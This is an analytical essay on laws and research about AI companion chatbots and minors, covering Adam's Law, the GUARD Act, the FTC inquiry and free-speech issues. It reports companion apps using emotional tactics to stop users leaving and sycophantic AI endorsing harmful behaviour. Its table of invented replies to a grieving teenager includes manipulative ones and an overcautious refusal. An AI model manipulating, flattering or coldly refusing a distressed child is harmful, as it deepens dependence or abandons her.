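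The list also leaves out friends. A California State Senate press release describes the bill as covering manipulative outputs that "foster reliance and promote isolation from friends and family". The signed text covers reliance and protects conversations with adults about health and safety, but it doesn't mention friendships. It apparently allows a chatbot to tell the girl who missed the party that her friend is worthless, though it prohibits the chatbot from adding that it understands her in a way her friend never could.

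Adam's Law also regulates how the product works. It limits time and notifications, and it requires persistent conversational memory to be off by default, with only a parent able to turn it on. The memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety and for the user's preferences. A chatbot that doesn't retain earlier conversations is much less useful as a confidant, so this rule may reduce dependence more than any rule about wording.

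New York's S9051B, which California's staff describe as building on the language of AB 1064, similarly bans chatbots from claiming to have emotions and also restricts the reuse of what a minor has confided. It goes further than California on relationships by barring a chatbot from implying that it is the child's friend. California's clause covers claims of special understanding, but probably not a plain statement of friendship.

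### What studies of adults have found

The 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI also compared different ways of using a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects, or whatever they liked.

In the trial, people who talked with the chatbot about personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on it. A rule that steered teenagers away from personal conversations might therefore make them less lonely but more dependent. Voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce both loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without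 one.

Other experiments have found short-term benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest of these studies lasted a week. A companion could well relieve loneliness each evening without addressing its cause.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025) also examined what companion apps write when a user tries to leave. A language model posed as users, chatted with five popular apps and then said goodbye. On average, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some expressed hurt that the user was going so soon, some ignored the goodbye, and some hinted at a secret or a photo that the user would miss.

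The researchers then tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and hints that aroused curiosity worked best. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some replied only to object, and a company that measured engagement by counting messages would have included those replies.

Adam's Law covers a chatbot that asks a child not to go, because that discourages a break. Its coverage is least clear for the tactic that worked best, which is offering to reveal something before the child leaves. The chatbot has not told the child to stay, though a court might still find that the offer discourages a break. The clause removed from SB 243 would have easily covered this tactic.

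Flattery also has measurable effects. According to California's staff, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more certain that they had been right. Users also trusted flattering systems more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies little commercial reason to correct the problem.

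### Why adults are a poor guide to children

None of these experiments shows whether chatbots keep children from learning social skills, such as how to make up with a friend. An adult who argues less gracefully after a flattering conversation already has those skills, but a 12-year-old is still learning them. If chatbots do interfere, she would form fewer friendships over the years, and a four-week trial that found no harm in adults would not rule this out.

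The effects could be larger in children than in adults, because early adolescents are very sensitive to approval, or smaller, because most children have parents and teachers who see them every day and may notice a change. Results from adults therefore can't simply be applied to children. The audit of goodbyes is more useful here because it measured the apps' behavior rather than people's, but its simulated users didn't claim to be children.

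There is less research on adolescents. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's advice about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot used warm, committed language, as a friend would, and in the other it said it was a machine and kept to information. The adolescents preferred the friendly version more often, though they found both about equally helpful. Those who preferred it had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others.

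This finding supports the clauses on feelings and special relationships, because it suggests that such language appeals most to the children with the fewest alternatives. But the participants only read transcripts, and the study measured what attracted them without tracking what happened to them afterwards.

Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. The share who were dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence in the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This suggests that mental health problems lead to dependence on AI more than the reverse, at least in the short run. The surveys covered AI of every kind, including homework tools, so the findings may have little bearing on companion chatbots.

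Teenagers' own accounts are more worrying. Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who gave their ages as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for fun or comfort and later described lost sleep, falling grades, and failed attempts to quit. The study shows that some teenagers recognise dependence in themselves and want to stop, but it can't measure how common dependence is, because people who post about a problem are likely to have one.

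### A 14-year-old whose grandmother has died

Suppose it is 11 p.m. and a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that her grandmother died this morning. She doesn't want to wake her mother, who has been crying all day, so she asks the chatbot to stay and talk. She hasn't mentioned suicide, so the crisis protocol doesn't apply. The table lists eight invented replies and how Adam's Law would probably treat each one.

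| Reply | Adam's Law | Effect on the girl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "That's a terrible thing to lose. We can talk now. What was she like?" | Allowed | She gets to talk about her grandmother |
| "Your mum might be glad of company too. Do you want to work out what to say to her tomorrow?" | Allowed | She has a way back to her family |
| "My heart is breaking with yours." | Prohibited as a claim of emotion | She feels less alone, for a false reason |
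| "After all we've shared, I understand you like nobody else does." | Prohibited as a claim of a special relationship | She feels understood, and further from her mother |
| "Whenever it hurts, come to me first." | Prohibited as encouraging reliance | She has somewhere to turn, but it isn't a person |
| "Don't go to bed yet if talking helps." | Prohibited as discouraging a break | She gets company now and less sleep |
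| "I'm an AI and can't offer emotional support. Please speak to a trusted adult." | Allowed | She is alone at 11 p.m. |
| "Grief affects everyone differently. Here are six coping strategies." | Allowed | She gets a leaflet when she asked for company |

The prohibited replies sound kind, and a loving aunt might say any of them. Most would be true coming from her, and she could keep the promises. There is good reason to prohibit a chatbot from saying them, because its versions are false or direct the girl back to the product.

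The line between comfort and encouraging reliance is less clear. The law doesn't forbid the chatbot from giving the girl emotional support by talking to her tonight, but inviting her to bring it her grief from now on encourages her to rely on it. A reply such as "I'm here" falls between the two. "I'll always be here" is worse, partly because the default time limit will end the session after an hour. "I'm so sorry" literally expresses a feeling, but a court would probably treat it as ordinary politeness.

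The last two replies show the main weakness of a list of prohibitions, which is that an operator can comply with every item by making the chatbot useless to a grieving child. A cautious company will prefer the refusal because it can be penalized for a chatbot that is too warm but not for one that is too cold. The law's protection for information about abuse, neglect, bullying and "other unsafe circumstances" doesn't cover a death in the family, because that isn't an unsafe circumstance. The legislature could reduce the problem by stating that listening to a distressed child and helping her reach people she trusts do not count as encouraging reliance.

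If the girl returns the next evening, the chatbot won't carry over what she said about her grandmother's death unless a parent has turned memory on. The exception for reopening stored conversations starts at 16, so it doesn't help her. Having to explain the death again would be painful, though it might lead her to talk to her mother, who already knows. Keeping memory off by default is defensible for a habit that lasts months, but it is hard on a child in the first week after a death.

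### Are these terms too vague to enforce?

The California Chamber of Commerce called the March 2026 version of Adam's Law an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. By July, its coalition was arguing that operators couldn't apply the definition of sycophancy consistently, and it asked for a list of specific, identifiable conduct. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the term was too vague to comply with and would invite censorship. Much of the list in the signed law meets the coalition's request. Anyone can check whether a chatbot claimed to have feelings or asked for a gift, but deciding what counts as "disproportionate" praise or "encouraging reliance" still takes judgement.

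Consumer law has relied on such judgements for decades. California prohibits "unfair" business practices, and federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" ones. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy or choice. Regulators can enforce these terms. In 2022, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations that confusing buttons had led players to make unwanted purchases.

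This is a good reply, but the comparison isn't exact. An unwanted purchase leaves a record and has a price, whereas nobody can say how much praise a 12-year-old's poem should get. Courts and regulators have also spent many years deciding what "unfair" means, and Adam's Law will start without any such decisions.

If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, the clauses on praise and reliance will be the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in business regulation than in laws that restrict speech. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* (1968), it struck down a city's rules on films "not suitable for young persons" because the standard was too vague, and held that the aim of protecting children did not excuse the vagueness.

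Operators could make the praise clause much clearer by testing their chatbots for disproportionate praise. A company can give its chatbot a hundred good essays and a hundred bad ones, all presented as the work of 13-year-olds, and compare the replies. If the bad essays receive nearly as much praise as the good ones, the praise is disproportionate, even if nobody could tell from a single reply. The same method can test how the chatbot responds when users say goodbye. Because the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect replies, a court should give more weight to these results than to one effusive sentence.

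Public prosecutors will probably have to bring most of these cases. A child can sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". A 14-year-old who depends on a chatbot may feel content while using it, so she would have little to claim until she suffered serious harm. A prosecutor can seek penalties without proving that any child was distressed.

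## Whether minors should be kept out altogether

The GUARD Act would keep minors off companion chatbots altogether, whereas rules about what a chatbot may say to a child assume that the child may use one. Senator Hawley's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), requires an operator to bar any user whom its age check identifies as a minor from every companion it offers. The text makes no exception for parental consent, 17-year-olds or products with a good safety record.

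California's vetoed AB 1064 was a conditional ban. Under the text in AGORA, an operator could offer children a companion only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or offering therapy without professional supervision. A company could in principle have kept its young users by building a safer product, whereas the GUARD Act's ban would apply however safe the product was.

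### Who has to prove what

Under AB 1064, an operator would have judged for itself whether its product was safe, and would have had to defend that judgement only if someone sued. The bill required no trials, licence or report to a regulator, whereas a drug company must submit trial results to the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. AB 1064 was therefore weaker than a requirement to show that a product was safe, which is how supporters often described it.

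The bill also left unclear who would have had to prove whether a chatbot was foreseeably capable of harm. A plaintiff normally has to prove every part of a claim, so the attorney general might have had to prove that it was. But the bill prohibited companions for children "unless" they met the condition, and courts often expect a defendant who relies on an exception to prove that it applies.

| Law or proposal | Can minors use companions? | Who has to show what |
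| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 | Yes | An injured user must prove a violation |
| AB 1064 | Only if the product is not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Unclear; the operator must at least satisfy itself before launch |
| GUARD Act | No | No evidence of safety can lift the ban; only Congress can |
| Adam's Law | Yes, unless the operator excludes them or a parent blocks a child under 16 | The operator must assess risks before release and undergo audits; a prosecutor or family must prove a violation |

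An operator that had to prove it met AB 1064's condition would have struggled to do so. A million test conversations without a dangerous reply would not show that the chatbot was incapable of giving one. The bill's own findings state that safety measures become less effective in long conversations, and a prosecutor could have cited them against any companion that let children chat without limit.

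### The veto and the replies

Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" in his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. But he objected that the bill's restrictions were broad enough to keep minors from using these products at all. He argued that adolescents must learn how AI works and how to recognise its biases and errors, and that they can't do that if the law keeps them away from it. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

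The educational argument applies much more to AI in general than to companion chatbots. A 15-year-old can learn to check a chatbot's account of the French Revolution without using a companion chatbot. The argument therefore depends on whether AB 1064 would have shut minors out of general assistants.

A coalition led by CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, had asked Newsom for a veto, arguing that the bill would keep minors from using chatbots altogether. The committee's analysis gives two of the coalition's examples. A chatbot might offer ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager without knowing that she had an eating disorder. A 7-year-old might ask ChatGPT about Santa Claus, and the bill's rule against putting a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy might have required the chatbot to say that Santa isn't real.

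These criticisms of the drafting are fair, but AB 1064 covered only chatbots that asked unprompted questions about emotions. A developer could have stopped its assistant from asking children such questions and kept it available for homework. Newsom's warning was more accurate for true companion chatbots, which could hardly do without those questions and might never have met the safety condition.

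Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, answered him in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). She said the bill targeted the most harmful features and would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. She did not explain how a company could show that its companion was safe enough. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed industry pressure for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) and promised to bring back a stronger bill.

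Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's public statements also overstated the known harm. In her office's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025), she accused Newsom of siding with technology companies over more than 150 families whose children, she said, had died with encouragement from companion AI. Two days later, in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), she attributed a similar number of deaths to social media and AI together. The second statement is more plausible, since the bill's supporters had described the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as the first known cases of their kind.

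### From rival ballot measures to Adam's Law

Common Sense Media and OpenAI then planned competing ballot measures. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's measure mostly restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. In January 2026, they merged the two into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, which would have required age checks, parental controls and protections against emotional dependency (Common Sense Media, 2026). The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*).

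LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety groups objected to the measure because it focused on "severe harms" and left out mental and emotional distress. They also warned that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it, which is a serious drawback when the products change every few months. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced on 12 February that OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking the company to withdraw it completely.

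Adam's Law adopted much of the measure's framework and added harmful behaviours that AB 1064 had targeted. It lets minors use companion chatbots but requires operators to take reasonable measures to protect them. The Senate approved it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it together with a ban on "addictive" social media for teenagers (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), so he evidently doesn't object to every age limit.

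OpenAI backed the bill before the final vote. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it each week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is a good reason to preserve access to an assistant, but it is weak evidence about companionship, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT about algebra may also talk to it about loneliness. OpenAI also praised the bill for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The June version would have required the chatbot to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise, whereas the signed law is more lenient for 16- and 17-year-olds.

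It isn't clear whether OpenAI obtained that change. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to contact Newsom before the bill passed, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. OpenAI accepted independent audits and many new duties, so its support doesn't prove the law is weak. But it kept its teenage users and can afford compliance more easily than a startup can.

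Adam's Law may still lead some companies to exclude minors, because a small company may find that cheaper than building parental controls and paying for audits.

### The precautionary argument

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has proved that it causes harm. AB 1064's findings appeal to this idea when they describe giving children inadequately protected companions as "a reckless social experiment". The argument for a complete ban has four premises:

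1. Companions may cause grave harm to minors.
2. Good evidence of that harm will arrive only after many children have suffered it.
3. Children can't consent to the risk.
4. Children can get the benefits elsewhere.

**Grave harm.** No harm is graver than a child's death, and the lawsuits make it reasonable to take that possibility seriously. But the premise also needs some estimate of how likely the harm is, and nobody has a good one. Parents let children swim and cycle, even though some die doing so every year, because the risk to each child is small and the benefits are clear. Slower harms, such as poor social skills, would be less serious for each child but could affect many more children.

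A study that follows children from age 12 to 20 takes eight years, and by then the companion chatbots they used at 12 will no longer exist. This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence. However, a ban would delay the evidence further, because researchers can't follow the effects of ordinary use if it is illegal. An exception for supervised trials would reduce this problem, but the GUARD Act doesn't contain one.

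**Consent.** When children can't accept a risk for themselves, their parents usually decide for them. Federal rules for medical research on children generally require a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's agreement. California lets some mature 12-year-olds consent to their own counselling. So if children can't accept the risks of companion chatbots for themselves, that alone supports a parental veto more than a ban. The case for a ban also depends on parents being unable to judge these products, which is plausible for now, given Prinstein's testimony that most parents have no experience with them.

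**Benefits elsewhere.** A girl with close friends and a patient father can find the benefits of a companion chatbot elsewhere more easily than a boy whose family would reject him if they knew he was gay. American schools had about 376 students for every counsellor in 2023–24, according to the American School Counselor Association, and in July 2025 the federal government ended the 988 crisis line's dedicated service for LGBTQ young people. Some human help exists almost everywhere, but many teenagers won't find it at 2 a.m. or won't dare to use it.

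The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution can count against regulation as well as for it, because a ban has risks too. If a chatbot would have kept one isolated teenager in a thousand alive, a ban could also lead to deaths. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues that it makes sense to focus on avoiding the worst outcome when three conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities, some options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people would lose little by giving up the possible gains. Companion chatbots meet the first two conditions fairly well, but whether they meet the third depends on how much they help minors.

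### What companions may do for minors

In the July 2026 analysis of Adam's Law, California's privacy committee staff quote researchers who find that users value companion chatbots for their comfort, constant availability and lack of judgement. The researchers think these chatbots often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them.

The evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes mostly from short experiments on adults. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Even a few prevented deaths would matter greatly, but the survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died or abandoned the app because it made them feel worse.

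Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group over four weeks. The researchers had trained the chatbot for treatment and monitored its messages, so the result may not hold for a companion chatbot that improvises the role of a boyfriend.

Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots can help people improve their social skills. Lynn Koegel and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 30 autistic adolescents and adults, some of whom practised empathetic replies with Noora, a chatbot that gave them feedback. Those who practised improved more than those on a waiting list, and the improvement carried over to conversation with a person. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 39% of teenage users said they had used skills from their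 AI companions in real life, but the survey didn't measure whether those skills had improved.

Younger children may benefit in unusual circumstances. Deirdre Logan and colleagues (2019) gave 54 hospital patients aged 3 to 10 a robotic bear, a tablet version of the bear or an ordinary plush toy. Children who played with the robot reported more positive feelings than those with the plush toy. A hidden person operated the robot, and the children met it only briefly.

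The best evidence of benefit therefore concerns tools with a limited purpose and some human supervision. A well-drafted ban on companions could leave Noora available, because it can teach a skill without acting as a friend. Nobody has shown that open-ended companions help minors over a period of months. This strengthens the fourth premise for most children, but the isolated teenagers who might benefit most are the hardest to study and may be at the greatest risk of dependence.

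### Where the children would go

EFF gives the example of a family that wants an isolated teenager to practise social interaction with a conversational AI. The GUARD Act would forbid this even if the family wanted it. The teenager might then talk to a person, stop looking for help or find a product that does not comply with the law.

David Lang and colleagues (2025) found that after American states introduced age checks for pornography, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. The data include adults and measure searches rather than visits, but the pattern suggests that some people switched sites, and that banning minors from regulated companions would move some of them to unregulated ones. A determined 16-year-old could also run a freely available model on a home computer, with no operator to check their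 age.

Whether switching defeats the purpose of a ban depends on how many minors switch and how dangerous the new apps are. Suppose 100,000 minors use companion apps that seriously harm 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100 minors. After a ban, half stop using companion apps and the other 50,000 switch to new ones. If the new apps are equally dangerous, the number harmed falls to 50. If they are twice as dangerous, it stays at 100, and if they are three times as dangerous, it rises to 150.

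Teenagers who leave companion apps might also be better protected if they switch to general assistants, which gave crisis referrals far more often in tests by Brewster and colleagues. But the GUARD Act could keep minors off general assistants too, because an assistant may count as a companion when a user confides in it. Ambrose similarly opposes blanket bans, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools without targeting the actual risks.

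### Character.AI's own ban

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, a change close to a test of a ban. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then removed the feature for them by 25 November. The company said it would identify minors with its own age-prediction model and outside verification services.

In place of chat, it offered younger users Stories, a form of interactive fiction in which they pick characters and a premise and then make choices as the plot develops. They could also still create videos with characters. This separates interactive fiction from companionship, which companion apps usually combine. A 14-year-old can still explore an invented world, but without an ongoing relationship with a character that remembers her secrets. Lawmakers could make the same distinction by banning open-ended relationships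 with chatbots while still allowing fiction.

There seem to be no public data on where the teenagers went. A fall in minors' accounts at Character.AI could mean that teenagers returned to their friends, moved to another app or entered a false age. The Pew Research Center finished its survey of teenagers just before the change. Repeating the survey would at least show whether fewer of them now use Character.AI and whether their use of other chatbots has risen.

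Even good figures on Character.AI's exclusion of minors would come from an unusual case, because the company acted alone, under pressure from lawsuits, and its users could find a similar product in minutes. A national ban would also cover its competitors, so fewer teenagers would switch, but those who did would have worse products to choose from. In July 2026, the California committee's staff still listed the exclusion among the company's safety measures.

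### The free-speech problem

A ban could violate the First Amendment if what a chatbot writes counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Headlines that chatbots had no First Amendment protection therefore overstated the ruling. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

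The committee's staff support regulation by citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system makes choices that no human has made. The weak point in this argument is that the chatbot's users are still human. Sunstein, whom the staff also cite, accepts that restrictions on AI can violate people's rights. A 17-year-old who wants to discuss religion with an invented monk has an interest in that conversation even if an AI writes the monk's lines.

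Minors also have speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a case about violent video games, the Supreme Court denied that states have "a free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The Court was also unpersuaded by California's argument that its law helped parents, since not every parent wanted that help. The GUARD Act is more vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't let parents opt out.

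Supporters of age checks gained a major precedent in June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that Texas could require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from minors and that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it did not have to pass the strictest constitutional test. The ruling helps defend age checks for sexual chatbots, but helps much less with companions that only offer friendship, because minors have a right to most speech and no recognised right to pornography.

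Two months later, the Court allowed Mississippi to keep enforcing age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a law on companion chatbots violates the First Amendment.

If courts treat companion chatbots' output as speech, the GUARD Act's definition will be a problem because it depends partly on what a chatbot says, such as whether it expresses affection. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that single out speech by its content. Under that test, the government would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work well enough. Adam's Law, California's compromise, is an obvious candidate, so opponents could cite it against the federal ban. Congress could reply that regulating a product's design is different from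 censoring ideas, which is the question *Garcia* left open.

### What a ban assumes about childhood

Legislators could justify a ban on the grounds that companies have not tested companions on minors and should stop offering them to minors until they have. The same reasoning applies to an untested medicine, and it doesn't require a theory of childhood or a view about friendship. It also implies that the ban should end once good evidence shows that a product is safe.

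The GUARD Act would go further by excluding minors even from a companion that had passed every test. Supporters might defend this as a simple rule that Congress can repeal later. Otherwise they need to rely on a judgement about how children should grow up, for example that they should learn friendship only from people who can be hurt, bored or wrong. Many parents hold that view, and the research on conflict between friends gives it some support, but families who want a talking storyteller or a patient practice partner may reasonably disagree.

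A ban is easier to justify for young children than for older teenagers. An 8-year-old loses little by waiting, still depends on adults for most decisions and may believe that the chatbot cares about her. A 17-year-old will soon be an adult, and a ban gives him no practice in using a companion sensibly. Congress could bar younger children, let parents decide for older teenagers, and have both rules expire after five years unless it renews them.

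## Finding out what the products do to children

Outsiders know little about how long the heaviest teenage users talk to companion chatbots, at what hours, or what happens to them afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began asking the companies about this in September 2025. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports that some companies had released companions without adequately checking their effects on children. It gives three examples of harm: instructions for dangerous or illegal acts, obscene roleplay, and the misuse of personal information that children share because the chatbot seems like a friend. An investigator could find each of these in a transcript or a company's records, but would not find slower harms there, such as a friendship that fades over two years.

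The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the orders to seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI. No Democrats voted because President Trump had removed the two Democratic members earlier that year (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

### What the Commission asked

The model order, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, gives each company 45 days to answer 23 numbered requests under oath. Most cover the period since January 2022. Each company must explain:

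- how its companions make money, including any link it has drawn between revenue and time spent chatting
- what it has done, or plans to do, to make chats longer or more frequent
- how it designs, approves and withdraws characters, and which 100 are most popular in each age group
- how it tested for negative impacts before and after release, and why it rejected any safeguards it considered
- how it decided how much sexual conversation to allow with minors
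- what it tells the public about risks, suitable ages and parental controls
- what personal information it collects, how long it keeps it and who else receives it.

The requests for figures may be the most useful. Companies must report the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily minutes for each age group, month by month. The 95th percentile shows the least time that the heaviest 5% of users spend, which an average would hide. With these figures, California's legislators could have checked how many teenagers would ever see a reminder after three hours. The Commission also asks when during the day minors chat, which matters for their sleep, and how many users have turned on parental controls.

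Everyone from 13 to 17 counts as a teen, so a company can report 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds together unless it uses narrower age groups itself.

The three commissioners emphasised different things. In the FTC's announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson stressed both protecting children and keeping the United States ahead in AI. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) began with Adam Raine's death and called chatbots "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) came closest to asking about development. Holyoak had urged a study of how companions might affect young people's "social relationships, mental health, and well-being". None of the 23 requests mentions friendships or family relationships.

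### What a 6(b) study can do

The Commission can take a company to court for not answering a 6(b) order, and a company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the order. *AI companion bots* (2025), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a 6(b) study usually ends in a staff report with recommendations, and that what the staff learn can guide later cases. The Commission reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so the public may learn that a company found a problem without learning which company it was.

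Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that these studies usually take about five years. Two recent ones were faster. In December 2020, the Commission ordered nine social media and video companies to provide information, and it published its report in September 2024. The FTC (2025) released its report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers a year after sending the orders for that study.

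Ferguson expects the chatbot report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said he had chosen only a few companies so that the report would come out before the industry had changed beyond recognition. In June 2026, about eight months after a 45-day deadline would normally have expired, he said data was already arriving. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published any findings or brought any case from the study. Ferguson hopes the report will help state legislators, but twelve states have already passed companion chatbot laws.

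The study may also provide little information about toys, because none of the seven companies is primarily a toy maker. In a March letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) supported the study but were particularly concerned about chatbots in toys for young children.

The Commission's separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that such investigations can lead to civil penalties. Any penalty for OpenAI in that investigation would not result from the companion study.

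### Who decides what counts as a negative impact

The order defines a negative impact as "any actual or potential adverse effect" connected with a chatbot's output, design or use, which is broad enough to include a lost friendship. But the Commission asks each company how it chose which impacts to monitor and what it found. A company that monitored suicide and sexual content, but never checked whether its users still saw their friends, could answer truthfully without mentioning friends.

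The Commission partly anticipated this. Each company must also report the ten most common topics of complaint that it doesn't already treat as negative impacts, along with concerns raised by its own staff. Complaints are a good way to learn about shocking events, because a mother who finds a chatbot propositioning her son will probably write to the company. A mother whose daughter had four close friends two years ago and now has two is much less likely to write, and the daughter may not have connected the change to the chatbot either.

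Asking the companies is still a sensible way to begin. The Commission can't know in advance what tests they have run, and learning that a company had run none would be revealing, especially if a competitor had run some. Usage figures also don't depend on how a company defines harm. They could show that a small group of teenagers chats past midnight every night, but not how those teenagers would have slept without the chatbot.

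### Risk assessments and audits

Adam's Law goes further because the legislature, rather than each company, names the kinds of harm to look for. The text on GovBuddy requires an operator that admits minors, from July 2027, to assess the risk of each "covered harm" before it releases a new or substantially modified companion. The operator must describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not doing more. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

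The operator still chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough. An outside auditor must review its compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The operator must also be audited before any major update that it judges to increase the risk to children.

An auditor examines whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law. The audit covers the operator's tests of its safeguards, but not whether children who use the product are doing well. The only research with real children that the law expressly requires is a test of whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

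The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general receives a fuller summary and may demand the whole report for cause. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, the April 2026 version gave the attorney general a stronger role, which included writing regulations and publishing an annual report on the audits. The signed law requires neither, so no official has to compare operators' results.

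The audits also start with the wrong companies. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and most makers of dedicated companion apps earn far less. These apps did much worse than general assistants in the simulated crises. Audits are expensive, so an exemption for small firms is understandable, but the number of minors who use a product would be a better basis for it than the company's revenue.

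### Harm to "a reasonable child"

Adam's Law covers four kinds of harm: foreseeable physical or financial harm, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The second matters most for development.

In the spring of 2026, the bill had "or" where the law now has "and". *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) quoted the earlier wording and called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks ahead. Under that wording, a chatbot that foreseeably left a child in a bad mood for an evening might have caused covered harm. The signed version avoids that result, but it is stricter about financial harm than emotional harm. Financial harm need only be foreseeable, so a chatbot that misleads a child into spending $5 has caused covered harm, while one that causes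 her to lose her best friend probably hasn't.

Courts normally use the idea of a "reasonable child" to decide whether a child was careless, comparing her with a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Adam's Law instead applies the idea to how badly a child is affected, and doesn't specify whether the imagined child shares the real one's age or difficulties. In injury law, by contrast, someone at fault is generally liable for the harm to the actual victim, even if that person was unusually vulnerable. A driver who negligently hits a man with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if most people would have had only a bruise.

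A lonely 15-year-old might talk to a companion chatbot every evening and, over a winter, stop going to her only club. The operator could argue that a child with plenty of friends would have lost interest in a week. A court should still have little trouble treating a lonely child as a reasonable one, because the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that about one in five teenagers is lonely, and companions are likely to attract them.

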